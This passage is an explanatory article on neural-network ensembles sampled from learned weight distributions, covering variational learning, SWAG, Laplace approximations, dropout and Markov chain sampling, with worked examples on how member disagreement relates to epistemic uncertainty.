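# Ensembles of neural networks sampled from a learned weight distribution: predictive uncertainty and the accuracy of the sampled networks

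## What is an ensemble sampled from a distribution over weights?

A neural network is a mathematical function whose output for a given input is determined by a large number of adjustable values, called weights. Training usually produces one set of weights, and so one network. For an ensemble sampled from a weight distribution, a learning method instead fits a probability distribution over all the weights at once, and the user draws several complete sets of weights from it. Each set gives a working network, which is a sampled member of the ensemble. Users average the members' outputs to get a prediction, and treat the spread, meaning how much those outputs differ for the same input, as a sign of how uncertain the prediction is.

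The aim of sampling an ensemble is to tell a well-founded answer from a guess. A classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs gives two probabilities that sum to one for any image. A photograph of a fox is an out-of-distribution input, meaning a kind of input absent from the training data, but its two probabilities may look just like those for a dog. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) write in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* that people may never question a wrong answer given with 95% confidence, whereas a report of high uncertainty lets a person step in before anyone acts on the answer.

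### One network among many

A neural network is a function f(x; w) of an input x and the full list of its weights w. In classification, the last step is the softmax, which turns raw scores into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each score by the sum of the exponentials. Training changes w in small steps to lower a loss, usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label, summed over the training examples. Training ends with a single setting of the weights, called the point estimate.

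Training the same architecture on the same data from different random starting weights produces different final weights. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in the university lecture notes *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, describes these end points as different but in a sense equivalent, since their loss or accuracy is usually very close. The training data therefore do not determine a single set of weights. Two networks that agree on nearly every training example can still disagree on an input unlike any of those examples, and someone who has only one of the networks cannot see the disagreement.

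A deep ensemble, which Lakshminarayanan and colleagues proposed in 2017, directly uses the variation between training runs. It consists of several networks, typically five, trained separately on the same data with the same architecture and settings but different random starting weights. The ensemble averages their probabilities. Each network needs its own training run. With a weight distribution, most of the computation goes into learning the distribution, which is done once, and each further member then requires a draw of weights and a pass of the input through the resulting network.

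### Bayes' rule for weights

Probability theory has a standard recipe for a distribution over unknown quantities. For the weights w and the training data D it reads

p(w | D) = p(D | w) p(w) / p(D).

The prior p(w) is a distribution over weights that the modeller chooses before seeing any data, often a Gaussian centred on zero. The likelihood p(D | w) is the probability of the observed outcomes if the weights were w, so it is high for weights that fit the data well. The posterior p(w | D) is the product of the two, rescaled to integrate to one. Its density is high for weights that fit the data and are plausible under the prior.

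The rescaling is difficult because the denominator p(D) is an integral of likelihood times prior over every possible weight setting. The thesis chapter *The Language of Uncertainty* explains that this integral can be solved exactly for simple models such as linear regression. Neural networks don't allow an exact solution, so practical methods learn an approximation to the posterior instead. A "weight distribution" may therefore be the exact posterior, a rough approximation of it, or something that only loosely fits the term.

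To predict the outcome y for a new input x, the Bayesian recipe averages over all weights in proportion to their posterior density:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw.

This integral is out of reach too, but a finite number S of draws w_1, …, w_S from the posterior approximates it:

p(y | x) ≈ (1/S) Σ p(y | x, w_s).

The pooled prediction is an average in which each sampled network counts equally, because more probable weights are already drawn more often. More draws approximate the average over the full distribution more closely but take more computation.

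### A model with one weight

The whole procedure can be worked out by hand for a network with a single weight w. The model is y = wx plus Gaussian noise with variance 1, and the prior on w is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. Suppose the data are three measurements at x = 1, with outcomes 1, 2 and 3. The posterior depends on the data only through the sums Σx² = 3 and Σxy = 6.

Bayes' rule multiplies the likelihood, proportional to exp(−½ Σ(y − wx)²), by the prior, proportional to exp(−½ w²). Expanding the squares and dropping every term without w leaves an exponent of −½(4w² − 12w), where the 4 is Σx² + 1 and the 12 is twice Σxy. Completing the square gives −½ · 4(w − 1.5)² plus a constant, so the posterior is N(1.5, 0.25), a Gaussian with mean 1.5 and variance 0.25. Ordinary least squares gives a slope of 6/3 = 2. The posterior mean is lower because the prior is centred on zero.

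A sampled member is now a slope drawn from this Gaussian, which has standard deviation 0.5. The slopes one standard deviation below and above the centre are 1.0 and 2.0, so the corresponding members predict 1 and 2 at x = 1, and 10 and 20 at x = 10. The standard deviation of the members' predictions is 0.5 times the absolute value of x, so it is 0.5 at x = 1, where the data lie, and 5 at x = 10, far from the data.

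With a hundred times the data in the same proportions, Σx² = 300 and Σxy = 600. The posterior variance falls to 1/301 and the mean moves to about 1.99.

| | Σx² = 3 | Σx² = 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Centre of the posterior | 1.5 | 1.99 |
| Spread of predictions at x = 1 | 0.5 | 0.058 |
| Spread of predictions at x = 10 | 5 | 0.58 |
| Standard deviation of the noise | 1 | 1 |
| Total standard deviation at x = 10 | 5.10 | 1.15 |

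The last row combines the two sources by adding their variances, for instance 25 + 1 = 26 in the first column. More data shrink the spread by a factor of about ten but do not change the noise.

At x = 0 the spread is zero even though there is no data there, because the model allows only lines through the origin. Every member therefore predicts 0 at that point, whatever the true value is. Spread measures the uncertainty that remains within a model, and doesn't reflect errors that all the members share.

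### Two sorts of uncertainty

The spread in the example is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge that more data or a better model could reduce. The noise is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from the outcome itself and remains however much we learn. Valdenegro-Toro illustrates aleatoric uncertainty with the example of measuring a table repeatedly with a ruler. The readings differ slightly because the marks on the ruler never line up perfectly with the table's edge. Taking many readings may reduce the epistemic uncertainty about the table's length, but the next reading will vary as much as the first.

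The lecture notes illustrate epistemic uncertainty with a classifier trained on 100 pictures of dogs and one of a cat. It does reasonably well on dogs but fails on many cats. The failures come from having too few cats in the training data, not from inherent randomness in whether an animal is a cat, so more cat pictures would fix much of the problem.

Gillis and Trappenberg stress that the split between noise and learnable variation is a modelling convention, since the same variability may count as either, depending on the class of models and the input features. For example, variation in crop yield due to rainfall counts as noise if nobody has recorded the rain, but much of it becomes learnable once rainfall measurements are added to the inputs. For classification, an entropy-based formula divides an ensemble's total uncertainty in a similar way.

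### Measuring accuracy and uncertainty

Accuracy is the share of inputs for which the class with the highest predicted probability is correct. It doesn't depend on how high that probability is, so a correct prediction made with 51% probability counts the same as one made with 99%.

Negative log-likelihood takes a prediction's confidence into account. It is the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the prediction gave to the outcome that occurred. A correct class with probability 0.9 contributes 0.105, and one with probability 0.01 contributes 4.6, so confident mistakes raise the average sharply. For a numerical outcome and a Gaussian prediction with mean μ and variance σ², the measure is, up to constants, log σ² + (y − μ)²/σ². It is high when the error is large relative to the stated variance, and also when the stated variance is needlessly large. Negative log-likelihood is a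 proper scoring rule, meaning that on average only the true probabilities give the best score.

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 70% of the predictions it makes with 70% confidence should be correct. To compute the expected calibration error, one groups predictions into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin. If 600 predictions have 90% confidence and 80% accuracy, and another 400 have 60% confidence and 60% accuracy, the expected calibration error is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06. The result depends on how the bins are chosen. A useless classifier can also have a low error. For example, one that ignores its input and always gives the overall class frequencies is well calibrated.

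The usual measure of how well an ensemble detects out-of-distribution inputs is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Computing it requires a score for each input, such as the spread or the entropy of the pooled prediction, and two sets of test inputs, one familiar and one unfamiliar. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input has a higher score than a randomly chosen familiar one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect separation.

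Accuracy, likelihood and calibration can be measured for a single sampled member or for the pooled prediction, and the results can differ a great deal. The pooled prediction can score well even when the members are rather poor. For example, if three members classify an input with two possible classes and give the correct class probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.9, two of them are wrong, but the pooled probability is 0.6 and the pooled answer is right. If the probabilities are 0.55, 0.55 and 0.1, most members are right but the pooled answer is wrong. The pooled negative log-likelihood, however, can never be worse than the average of the members' values (0.51 against 0.57 in the first case).

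### Origins

The idea is older than deep learning. *The Language of Uncertainty* traces it to AT&T Bell Laboratories, where Denker and colleagues proposed a prior over network weights in 1987 and Tishby, Levin and Solla worked out a statistical framework two years later. MacKay (1992), in *A Practical Bayesian Framework for Backpropagation Networks*, made the approach usable, with error bars on both the weights and the outputs. Neal (1992), in *Bayesian Training of Backpropagation Networks by the Hybrid Monte Carlo Method*, replaced the earlier Gaussian approximations with simulated samples, which can approximate the true predictive distribution as closely as one likes. His later doctoral thesis, *Bayesian Learning for Neural Networks*, reported good results for large networks on small data sets. Hinton and van Camp (1993), in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description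 Length of the Weights*, wanted instead to make networks generalise well by limiting the information in their weights. They trained a Gaussian distribution over weight vectors, with one mean and one variance per weight, rather than a single weight vector.

### The condition on the members

Hinton and van Camp also gave a formula for the expected squared error of a sampled network on a training example. For a network with one hidden layer and linear outputs, it is the squared error of the average output plus the variance that the noise in the weights adds to the output. For a given average output, more spread among the sampled networks' outputs on the training data therefore means a higher average error.

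In the one-weight example, sampling from the posterior increases the error only modestly. The central slope of 1.5, which serves as the point estimate, has a total squared error of 2.75 on the three measurements, and a member drawn from the posterior has an expected error of 2.75 + 3 × 0.25 = 3.5. Widening the distribution from a standard deviation of 0.5 to 5, with the same centre, raises a member's expected error to 77.75. Slopes of 6.5 and −3.5 become ordinary draws, although the measurements make them very improbable. The average of many members' predictions barely changes, so its squared error stays near 2.75 and does not reveal the members' larger errors. The pooled negative log-likelihood would rise, because the pooled distribution is now far too wide. Members or their pooled prediction underfit when they fit the training data worse than the point estimate does, and the members of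 the widened distribution underfit badly.

The spread at x = 1 is ten times larger than before because someone picked a larger width, although the data are just as informative. Disagreement between members reflects what the data leave open only if each member fits the data well enough that one could have accepted it as the outcome of training. That condition is easy to meet with a single weight and an exact posterior. Do networks with millions of weights still meet it when their weights come from a learned distribution?

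## How is a distribution over weights learned, and how is a network drawn from it?

A learning method must first fix the form of its weight distribution, and storage limits the choice. For a network with 10 million weights, a point estimate consists of 10 million numbers, or 40 megabytes at four bytes each. A Gaussian with a diagonal covariance matrix, in which every weight varies independently, needs a mean and a variance per weight, or 20 million numbers. A full covariance matrix has an entry for every pair of weights, which comes to 10^14 entries, or 400 terabytes. Storing each pair only once reduces this to about 200 terabytes. Drawing a network from a Gaussian with a full covariance matrix would also require a square root of the matrix. The work for that grows with the cube of the number of weights, to more than 10^20 operations here. Practical methods therefore leave out most of the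 covariances.

A diagonal Gaussian can't represent correlations between weights. Suppose that the data depend only on the sum of two weights and fix it to within a standard deviation of 0.1, while their difference has a standard deviation of 1.4. Each weight then has a standard deviation of about 0.7, but when one is high the other must be low. If a diagonal Gaussian keeps the 0.7 for each weight, the sum has a standard deviation of 1.0, ten times too much, and the sampled networks stop fitting the data. If it narrows each weight to 0.1, the sum has a tolerable standard deviation of 0.14, but the difference also falls to 0.14, which removes most of the real uncertainty.

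### Variational learning

Variational learning starts from a family of distributions that are easy to store and sample, usually diagonal Gaussians, and searches the family for the distribution q(w) closest to the posterior. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log q(w) − log p(w | D) over weights drawn from q. The posterior contains the intractable p(D), but log p(D) is the same for every q and so drops out of the search. What remains to minimise is

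F(q) = E_q[−log p(D | w)] + KL(q ‖ p(w)).

The first term is the ordinary training loss, averaged over networks drawn from q. Minimizing it alone would shrink q to a single point at the best-fitting weights. The second term is the divergence of q from the prior. It grows without limit as any variance of q approaches zero, which prevents this collapse.

For the one-weight model with measurements 1, 2 and 3, let q be a Gaussian with mean m and variance s². Up to constants, the expected loss is ½[Σ(y − m)² + 3s²] and the divergence from the prior is ½[m² + s² − log s²]. Setting the derivative of their sum with respect to m to zero gives 4m = 6, and doing the same for s² gives 1/s² = 4. So q is N(1.5, 0.25), which is the exact posterior because the posterior is also Gaussian.

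A real network's posterior doesn't match q exactly, and the divergence penalises some mismatches less than others. As Balabanov, Mehlig and Linander point out in *Bayesian posterior approximation with stochastic ensembles* (2022), the divergence disregards regions of weight space where q is small, so q may miss important parts of the posterior with little increase in the divergence. In the two-weight case, minimising the divergence gives the narrow Gaussian, with a standard deviation of 0.1 per weight.

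The practical difficulty is to adjust the mean and width of a distribution when the loss depends on random draws from it. Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues (2015), in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, did this with a method called Bayes by Backprop, which writes each draw as

w = μ + σ ∘ ε, with ε ~ N(0, I),

where ∘ means multiplication weight by weight. All the randomness is in ε, which doesn't depend on μ or σ, so for a given ε the loss is an ordinary differentiable function of both. One training step goes as follows.

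1. Draw a standard normal number for every weight and form w.
2. Run a small batch of training examples through the network with weights w, and compute the gradient g of the loss with respect to w by backpropagation, as in normal training.
3. Take g as the loss gradient for μ and g ∘ ε as the loss gradient for σ, and add the gradients of the divergence term to each.
4. Move μ and σ a small step downhill. (The method actually stores ρ, with σ = log(1 + exp ρ), so that σ stays positive.)

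For example, if μ = 0.8, σ = 0.1 and ε = −1.2, the drawn weight is 0.68. If the loss rises by 2 per unit of w at that point, the gradient is 2 for μ and −2.4 for σ, so gradient descent widens the distribution. A draw with ε = +1.2 and the same slope would give a gradient of +2.4 for σ and narrow the distribution by the same amount. These opposite gradients cancel except for the effect of curvature, so a single draw gives a very noisy estimate of how σ should change.

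Drawing a member of the example network takes 10 million random numbers, with one multiplication and one addition for each. Blundell and colleagues described the result as an infinite ensemble with twice the parameters of a single network. Their prior was a fixed mixture of a wide and a narrow Gaussian, both centred on zero. Adjusting this prior during training made results worse, because its few parameters quickly adapted to the poor early weights and then kept the network's weights near those values. They also spread the divergence term unevenly over the batches in each pass through the data, with about half on the first batch, a quarter on the second, and so on.

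Bayes by Backprop didn't scale well. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, objected that it doubled the number of parameters and converged more slowly. Maddox, Garipov and colleagues (2019), in *A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, noted that deep residual networks, then the standard image classifiers, were hard to train with variational methods.

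### Variances from the optimiser

Shen, Daheim and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks*, minimise the same kind of objective with a different algorithm, IVON (Improved Variational Online Newton). It exploits a link between width and curvature. Let h be the curvature of the average loss per training example along one weight, and N the number of examples. Varying that weight with variance σ² raises the expected total loss by about ½Nhσ². Balancing this against the divergence from a Gaussian prior gives

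σ² = 1 / (N(h + δ)),

where δ is the prior's contribution, in practice the usual weight decay (a penalty on large weights). In the one-weight model N = 3, h = 1 and δ = 1/3, so σ² = 1/4, which is again the exact value. An optimiser that knows the curvature therefore has no need to learn σ by gradient steps.

Curvature normally takes a lot of computation, but IVON estimates it at each step from the gradient at a randomly drawn weight, which training computes anyway. Near the mean m, the gradient at a drawn weight w is roughly g₀ + h(w − m), where g₀ is the gradient at the mean and h is the curvature. When this gradient is multiplied by (w − m)/σ² and averaged over draws, the g₀ term cancels because w falls above and below m equally often, and the other term averages to h.

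1. Draw w = m + σ ∘ ε and compute the batch gradient g at w.
2. Form the curvature estimate ĥ = g ∘ (w − m)/σ².
3. Update a running average of the gradient, and a much slower one of ĥ. A single ĥ can be negative, so the update of h includes a correction that keeps the average positive.
4. Move m against the averaged gradient plus δm, divided by h + δ, so that steps are shorter along sharply curved directions.
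5. Set σ = 1/√(N(h + δ)).

Adam, the most widely used optimiser for large networks, keeps two running averages for each weight, one of the gradient and one of its square. IVON keeps the gradient average but replaces the average of squares with h. It can compute σ from h when needed, so learning the variances takes hardly any more memory than running Adam. VOGN, an earlier method in the same family, estimated curvature by squaring each training example's gradient separately, which standard software doesn't do efficiently.

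Shen and colleagues timed the optimisers on ResNet-20, a small image classifier. AdamW (a common version of Adam) and IVON both took 0.38 hours, and VOGN took 0.68. On GPT-2 language models, IVON took 18.5 hours to AdamW's 15.0 at 125 million weights, and 44.7 hours to AdamW's 37.5 at 355 million. In the paper's summary, they call the computation required "nearly identical", which fits ResNet-20 better than the language models, where IVON took about a fifth longer. They suggest that the sampling step and unoptimised code may explain the difference. They also found that IVON works badly with batch normalisation, a common layer that rescales a network's internal signals.

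The starting value of h sets how much noise the weights have early in training. CIFAR-10 is a set of small photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 for training. On this dataset, a starting value of 0.5 gives each weight a standard deviation of about 0.006, and the pooled prediction reached 92.7% accuracy. A starting value of 0.001 gives a standard deviation of about 0.14, and accuracy stayed at 9.9%, no better than chance. Users can also replace N in the formula with another number. A smaller number widens the distribution, as a higher temperature would.

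### Dropout at prediction time

Dropout began as a remedy for overfitting. At each training step it sets a random selection of the network's units to zero, and for prediction the user normally switches it off and scales the weights to compensate. Gal and Ghahramani proposed leaving it on. Zeroing a unit has the same effect as zeroing the column of weights that carries its output to the next layer, so each random mask gives a different weight matrix,

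W = M · diag(z), with z_j ~ Bernoulli(p),

where M is the trained matrix and p is the probability that a unit stays. If a row of M is (2, −1, 3) and the mask is (1, 0, 1), the row becomes (2, 0, 3). A layer fed by 1,000 units has 2^1000 possible masks, although many are nearly alike in effect.

Only the trained weights and p have to be stored, so the example network still needs 10 million numbers. Training takes no extra work if the network already uses dropout; otherwise someone has to add dropout layers and retrain it. Gal and Ghahramani ran each input through the network several times and averaged the outputs. They drew fresh masks for every input, which is enough for a pooled prediction, but sampling one complete network as an ensemble member requires keeping the same masks for all inputs.

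The Bayesian reading of this procedure comes from a proof that training with dropout and weight decay approximately minimises a variational objective. The model behind that objective is a deep Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions, rather than the network with an ordinary weight prior. Balabanov and colleagues describe the weight distribution as, for each unit, a mixture of two very narrow Gaussians, one at the trained weights and one at zero. The width of this distribution depends heavily on p, which the user usually sets by hand, whereas IVON fits a separate width for each weight from the data.

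The three kinds of ensemble described so far differ in the distribution they draw weights from, as Oleksiienko and Iosifidis observe in *Layer Ensembles* (2022). Bayes by Backprop uses a Gaussian distribution and dropout uses a Bernoulli distribution. A deep ensemble in effect uses a categorical distribution over a handful of separately trained weight settings.

### Distributions read off the training run

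Standard training uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a random batch of examples. If the step size stays constant, this randomness keeps the weights moving around a region of good solutions. SWAG, the method of Maddox and colleagues, fits a Gaussian to the weights SGD reaches.

Starting from a trained network, SWAG continues SGD with a constant and fairly high learning rate and records the weights at intervals, typically once per pass through the data. It maintains the running average of the weights, w̄, and the running average of their squares. Suppose that one weight takes the values 0.4, 0.6, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.3. Its average is 0.5 and its average square is 0.27, so its variance is 0.27 − 0.25 = 0.02. These variances form a diagonal matrix Σ_diag. SWAG also stores the last K deviations of the recorded weights from the running average, as the columns of a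 matrix D. A draw is

w = w̄ + (1/√2) Σ_diag^{1/2} z₁ + (1/√(2(K − 1))) D z₂,

where z₁ contains one standard normal number per weight and z₂ contains only K. The first random term moves every weight independently. The second adds a random mixture of the K stored deviations, so weights that moved together during training also move together in the draw. Both terms include the variance of each weight, and the factors of √2 halve each contribution so that the total comes out right. The covariances between weights appear only in the second term, so they enter at half strength.

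With K = 20, the example network needs 10 million numbers for the average, 10 million for the squares and 200 million for the deviations, or 220 million in all. Drawing a network takes little computation, about K multiplications per weight. On ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs, Maddox and colleagues started from a trained network, ran 10 more passes through the data and recorded the weights four times per pass.

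They call the overhead of the diagonal version negligible, which is true of the running averages. But each drawn network also needs new batch-normalisation statistics, because the stored ones were computed with different weights. On ImageNet, that meant processing a tenth of the training data for each of 30 draws. In *Laplace Redux*, Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues (2021) timed the whole procedure and found that SWAG took almost twice as long to train as a single network and more than ten times as long to predict.

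The theoretical case for SWAG, summarised in *Bayesian Pseudo Posterior Mechanism for Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2025), is that the weights under SGD with a constant learning rate behave like a random process that settles into a stable distribution, which can be treated as an approximate posterior. Maddox and colleagues tested the theory's assumptions and found that they fail for deep networks, so the case for SWAG is mainly empirical. In a 164-layer image classifier, SWAG's distribution was wide in directions where the loss rose slowly, while the diagonal version had almost no variance in those directions. Even the full version covers only a tiny part of weight space, and its designers expect it to underestimate the variance in a random direction. *Bayesian Generative Adversarial Networks via Gaussian Approximation for Tabular Data Synthesis* (2026) uses SWAG with an adjustable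 scale in place of the factor of one half, and describes its practical applications as still niche.

*TRADI* (Franchi, Bursuc and colleagues, 2019) tracks the weights from the first training step instead of only over the last few passes. It treats each weight as a noisy measurement of an underlying mean and applies a Kalman filter, a standard procedure for tracking a moving quantity. At every step, the filter predicts that the mean moves with the gradient update and that the variance grows by the square of that update, then corrects both predictions using the weight's new value.

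TRADI sets the covariances between weights by a rule instead of tracking them. The closer two weights are in value, the higher the correlation they receive. This rule is a modelling convenience that nothing in the training data directly supports, but it allows a compact approximation with N random cosine functions, which gives a matrix R with one row per weight and N columns. A network's weights are drawn as w = μ + R z, where μ contains the mean of each weight and z contains N standard normal numbers. TRADI stores a mean and a standard deviation per weight, 20 million numbers for the example network, and computes R from these and the final weights.

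Tracking lengthened training from 30 to 41 minutes on CamVid, a set of street scenes in which the network labels every pixel, and from 13 hours 14 minutes to 15 hours 36 minutes on the larger StreetHazards. Training a deep ensemble took 5 hours on CamVid and 132 hours on StreetHazards. Franchi and colleagues also tried a simpler method, adding plain Gaussian noise to a trained network. On StreetHazards this ensemble detected unfamiliar objects with an AUROC of 57%, against 89% for TRADI, so the tracked widths seem to carry information there. On a third set of driving scenes, BDD Anomaly, the two ensembles scored 86.0% and 86.1%, and the single trained network also scored 86.0%.

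### The Laplace approximation

The Laplace approximation needs no change to training at all. It starts from the point estimate ŵ, the minimum of the training loss with weight decay included, and approximates the loss around it by a quadratic function:

L(w) ≈ L(ŵ) + ½ (w − ŵ)ᵀ H (w − ŵ).

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, and there is no first-order term because the slope at a minimum is zero. The posterior is proportional to exp(−L(w)), and the exponential of a negative quadratic is a Gaussian, so the approximation is N(ŵ, H⁻¹). In the one-weight model, H is Σx² + 1 = 4 and the variance is 1/4. All three methods give the same answer there because the loss is exactly quadratic, which it isn't in a deep network. The Laplace approximation extrapolates from the curvature at a single point, whereas IVON averages the curvature over the region from which it draws weights.

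The Hessian of a deep network can also have negative curvature in some directions, for which no Gaussian exists. Most implementations therefore use the Gauss-Newton matrix,

G = Σ_n J_nᵀ Λ_n J_n.

J_n contains the derivatives of the network's outputs on example n with respect to every weight, and Λ_n is the curvature of the loss with respect to those outputs. G has no directions of negative curvature, and adding the prior's constant curvature makes it invertible. But G has as many entries as the full covariance, so users have to simplify it.

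Suppose the 10 million weights form ten layers, each with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs. Keeping only the covariances within each layer leaves ten blocks of 10^12 entries, which is still too many. The usual solution is Kronecker factoring (KFAC), which approximates each layer's block by two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for its outputs. The block's entry for a pair of weights is the product of one entry from each matrix. The diagonal version keeps only one curvature value per weight. The last-layer version fixes all the earlier layers at the point estimate and applies the approximation only to the final one. If a final layer for ten classes is added after the other layers, it has only 10,000 weights, few enough to keep their full covariance matrix.

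| Shape of the covariance | Numbers stored, including the centre | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Diagonal | 20 million | 80 MB |
| Kronecker factors for each layer | 30 million | 120 MB |
| Full, last layer only | 110 million | 440 MB |
| Diagonal and 20 deviations, as in SWAG | 220 million | 880 MB |
| Full block for each layer | 10^13 | 40 TB |
| Full | 10^14 | 400 TB |

To draw a network, one multiplies a vector of standard normal numbers by a square root of the covariance and adds ŵ. In the diagonal version, this means dividing each random number by the square root of that weight's curvature. With Kronecker factors, it takes two multiplications of 1,000 × 1,000 matrices per layer. Sampling only the last layer takes the least computation, because all members share the earlier layers, which need to run only once per input. The members can therefore differ only in how they use the features from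 those layers.

The width depends on both the data and the prior variance. Users commonly tune the prior variance after training, either on held-out examples or by maximising the Laplace approximation's estimate of p(D).

Many published results for the Laplace approximation don't use sampled networks. Daxberger and colleagues report that averaging over draws can perform poorly when the curvature comes from the Gauss-Newton matrix. The common alternative is to replace the network with its linear approximation around ŵ, which turns the Gaussian over weights into a Gaussian over outputs with mean f(x; ŵ) and covariance J H⁻¹ Jᵀ. By default, their software uses Kronecker factors on the last layer and computes the prediction by formula. In their tests, this took negligibly more computation than a single network, while deep ensembles, variational learning and Markov chain sampling took two to five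 times as much. They also found diagonal covariances significantly worse than Kronecker factors. These comparisons evaluate the pooled prediction or the formula that replaces it, and don't show how accurate a single drawn network is.

Laplace approximations remain in use. The software package *laplax* (2025) fits them to trained networks. In *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization*, Qchohi and Rossi (2026) applied both IVON and a last-layer Laplace approximation to a six-layer transformer, the type of network used in current language models.

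### Markov chain sampling

Markov chain sampling produces a long sequence of weight settings instead of a formula for the distribution. Each setting comes from the previous one by a random step, and the steps are chosen so that, in the long run, the sequence visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. In the simplest version, the sampler proposes a small random move and always accepts it if the posterior density rises. If the density falls, it accepts the move with a probability equal to the ratio of the new density to the old. The intractable p(D) appears in both densities, so it cancels in this ratio. In the one-weight model, a move from 1.5 to 2 has a ratio of exp(−0.5), so the sampler accepts it 61% of the time.

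Small random moves explore millions of dimensions very slowly. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which Neal brought to neural networks, uses the gradient to make long moves that still have a good chance of acceptance. Each gradient requires the whole training set, and Balabanov and colleagues consider the method accurate but practical only for small models and data sets. Variants that need less computation add noise to ordinary SGD steps, but the resulting distribution has some error.

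The ensemble members are the weight settings that the sampler stores. A hundred of them for the example network contain a billion numbers and take up 4 gigabytes. Neighbouring settings in the sequence are usually so similar that the sampler has to run for many steps between one useful member and the next. Getting another network from a Gaussian only takes some random numbers, but here it requires resuming the chain.

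## Does disagreement among sampled networks measure epistemic uncertainty?

For classification, the standard way to turn disagreement into a number uses entropy, H(p) = −Σ p_k log₂ p_k, where p_k is the probability of class k. A certain prediction has an entropy of 0 bits, and an even split between two classes has 1 bit. For M members with predictions p_1, …, p_M and pooled prediction p̄,

H(p̄) = (1/M) Σ H(p_m) + I.

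The left side is the total uncertainty. The members' mean entropy serves as the estimate of aleatoric uncertainty, and the remainder, I, as the estimate of epistemic uncertainty. This remainder is the mutual information between the label and the choice of member, which is the average amount one would learn about the label by finding out which member to believe. It is zero if all members agree. Gillis and Trappenberg credit Depeweg and colleagues (2018) with formalising the decomposition and Smith and Gal (2018) with popularising it.

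Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Epistemic Neural Networks*, use the example of a drawing that people might label "rabbit" or "duck". If one ensemble member gives "rabbit" a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.1, the pooled probability is 0.5 and the total uncertainty is 1 bit. Each member's entropy is 0.47 bits, which leaves 0.53 bits of mutual information. If both members give 0.5, the total is still 1 bit, but the mean entropy is also 1 bit, so the mutual information is 0. This is usually taken to mean that more training could settle the label in the first case, and that the drawing itself is ambiguous in the second.

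Wimmer and colleagues objected in 2023 that mutual information lacks properties that a measure of ignorance should have. It isn't highest under complete ignorance, as *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) recounts. Members spread evenly over all probabilities from 0 to 1 have a mutual information of only 0.28 bits, compared with 1 bit if half of them give 0 and half give 1. Mutual information also changes when every member's probability shifts by the same amount. It rises from 0.03 to 0.09 bits when two members at 0.4 and 0.6 shift to 0.01 and 0.21.

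Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, give a reason to want the sensitivity to shifts. They proved that, with enough data and under standard statistical assumptions, the mutual information for two classes approaches v / (2p(1 − p)) in natural-log units, where p is the true probability and v is the variance of the members' estimates of it. The same variance therefore gives higher mutual information when the outcome is nearly certain. They consider this sensible because more data can remove doubt about a nearly certain outcome. Those who disagree can use the variance of each class's probability instead, as *An Isotropic Approach* does.

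### Inaccurate members also disagree

For numerical predictions, the usual measure of spread is the variance of the members' outputs. If f_m is a member's output, f̄ the average output and y the true value, then

(f̄ − y)² = (1/M) Σ (f_m − y)² − (1/M) Σ (f_m − f̄)².

The squared error of the ensemble's average prediction equals the members' mean squared error minus the variance of their predictions, which is a rearrangement of Hinton and van Camp's formula. If the true value is 2 and two members predict 1 and 3, their mean squared error and variance are both 1, so the average has an error of 0. If they predict 0 and 4, their mean squared error and variance both rise to 4, and the average still has an error of 0. If both predict 3, the variance is 0 and the average has a squared error of 1.

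Spread can never exceed the members' mean squared error, so a large spread proves that the members are inaccurate on average, but it doesn't show why. The data may be consistent with both values, or the sampling may have moved the weights away from a network that fitted the data well, as in the widened one-weight example. Spread alone is therefore no evidence of epistemic uncertainty.

Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) produced the same effect on purpose in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* by training ensembles of language models with a penalty that pushed the members' predictions apart. Spread rose at every model size, but so did each member's loss, which largely cancelled the benefit to the pooled loss. They concluded that the extra spread came mainly from worse members and that the penalty was pointless.

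### Errors that all members share

The spread of the members' predictions also misses any error that the members share. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, argue that this makes current estimates of epistemic uncertainty fundamentally incomplete. They trained a deep ensemble, whose members each output a mean and a noise variance, on data from a known function. For small inputs, the function oscillated quickly and the data had almost no noise. The members missed these oscillations in much the same way, so the spread stayed low where the pooled prediction was wrong.

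The error that disagreement missed was included in the estimate of aleatoric uncertainty. Suppose the true noise variance is 0.01 and every member misses the true mean by 0.5. The noise variance that best fits the data is then 0.01 + 0.25 = 0.26, so a user would mistake a correctable error for noise. The entropy formula has the same weakness. If all members lack the same information and spread their probabilities in the same way, that spread raises the mean entropy but not the mutual information.

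Jiménez and colleagues advise users to treat epistemic estimates as lower bounds on reducible uncertainty and to check separately for shared error on held-out data. The squared-error identity supports a lower bound on the members' average error, but not on the error of the pooled prediction. If the true value is 2, members that predict 0 and 4 disagree widely, yet their average is exactly right. The advice therefore works only if sampling hasn't made the members less accurate.

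Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured how much of the error is shared in language models. Their split uses the ordinary loss for predicting the next piece of text:

L̄ − E = (L̄ − L_pool) + (L_pool − E).

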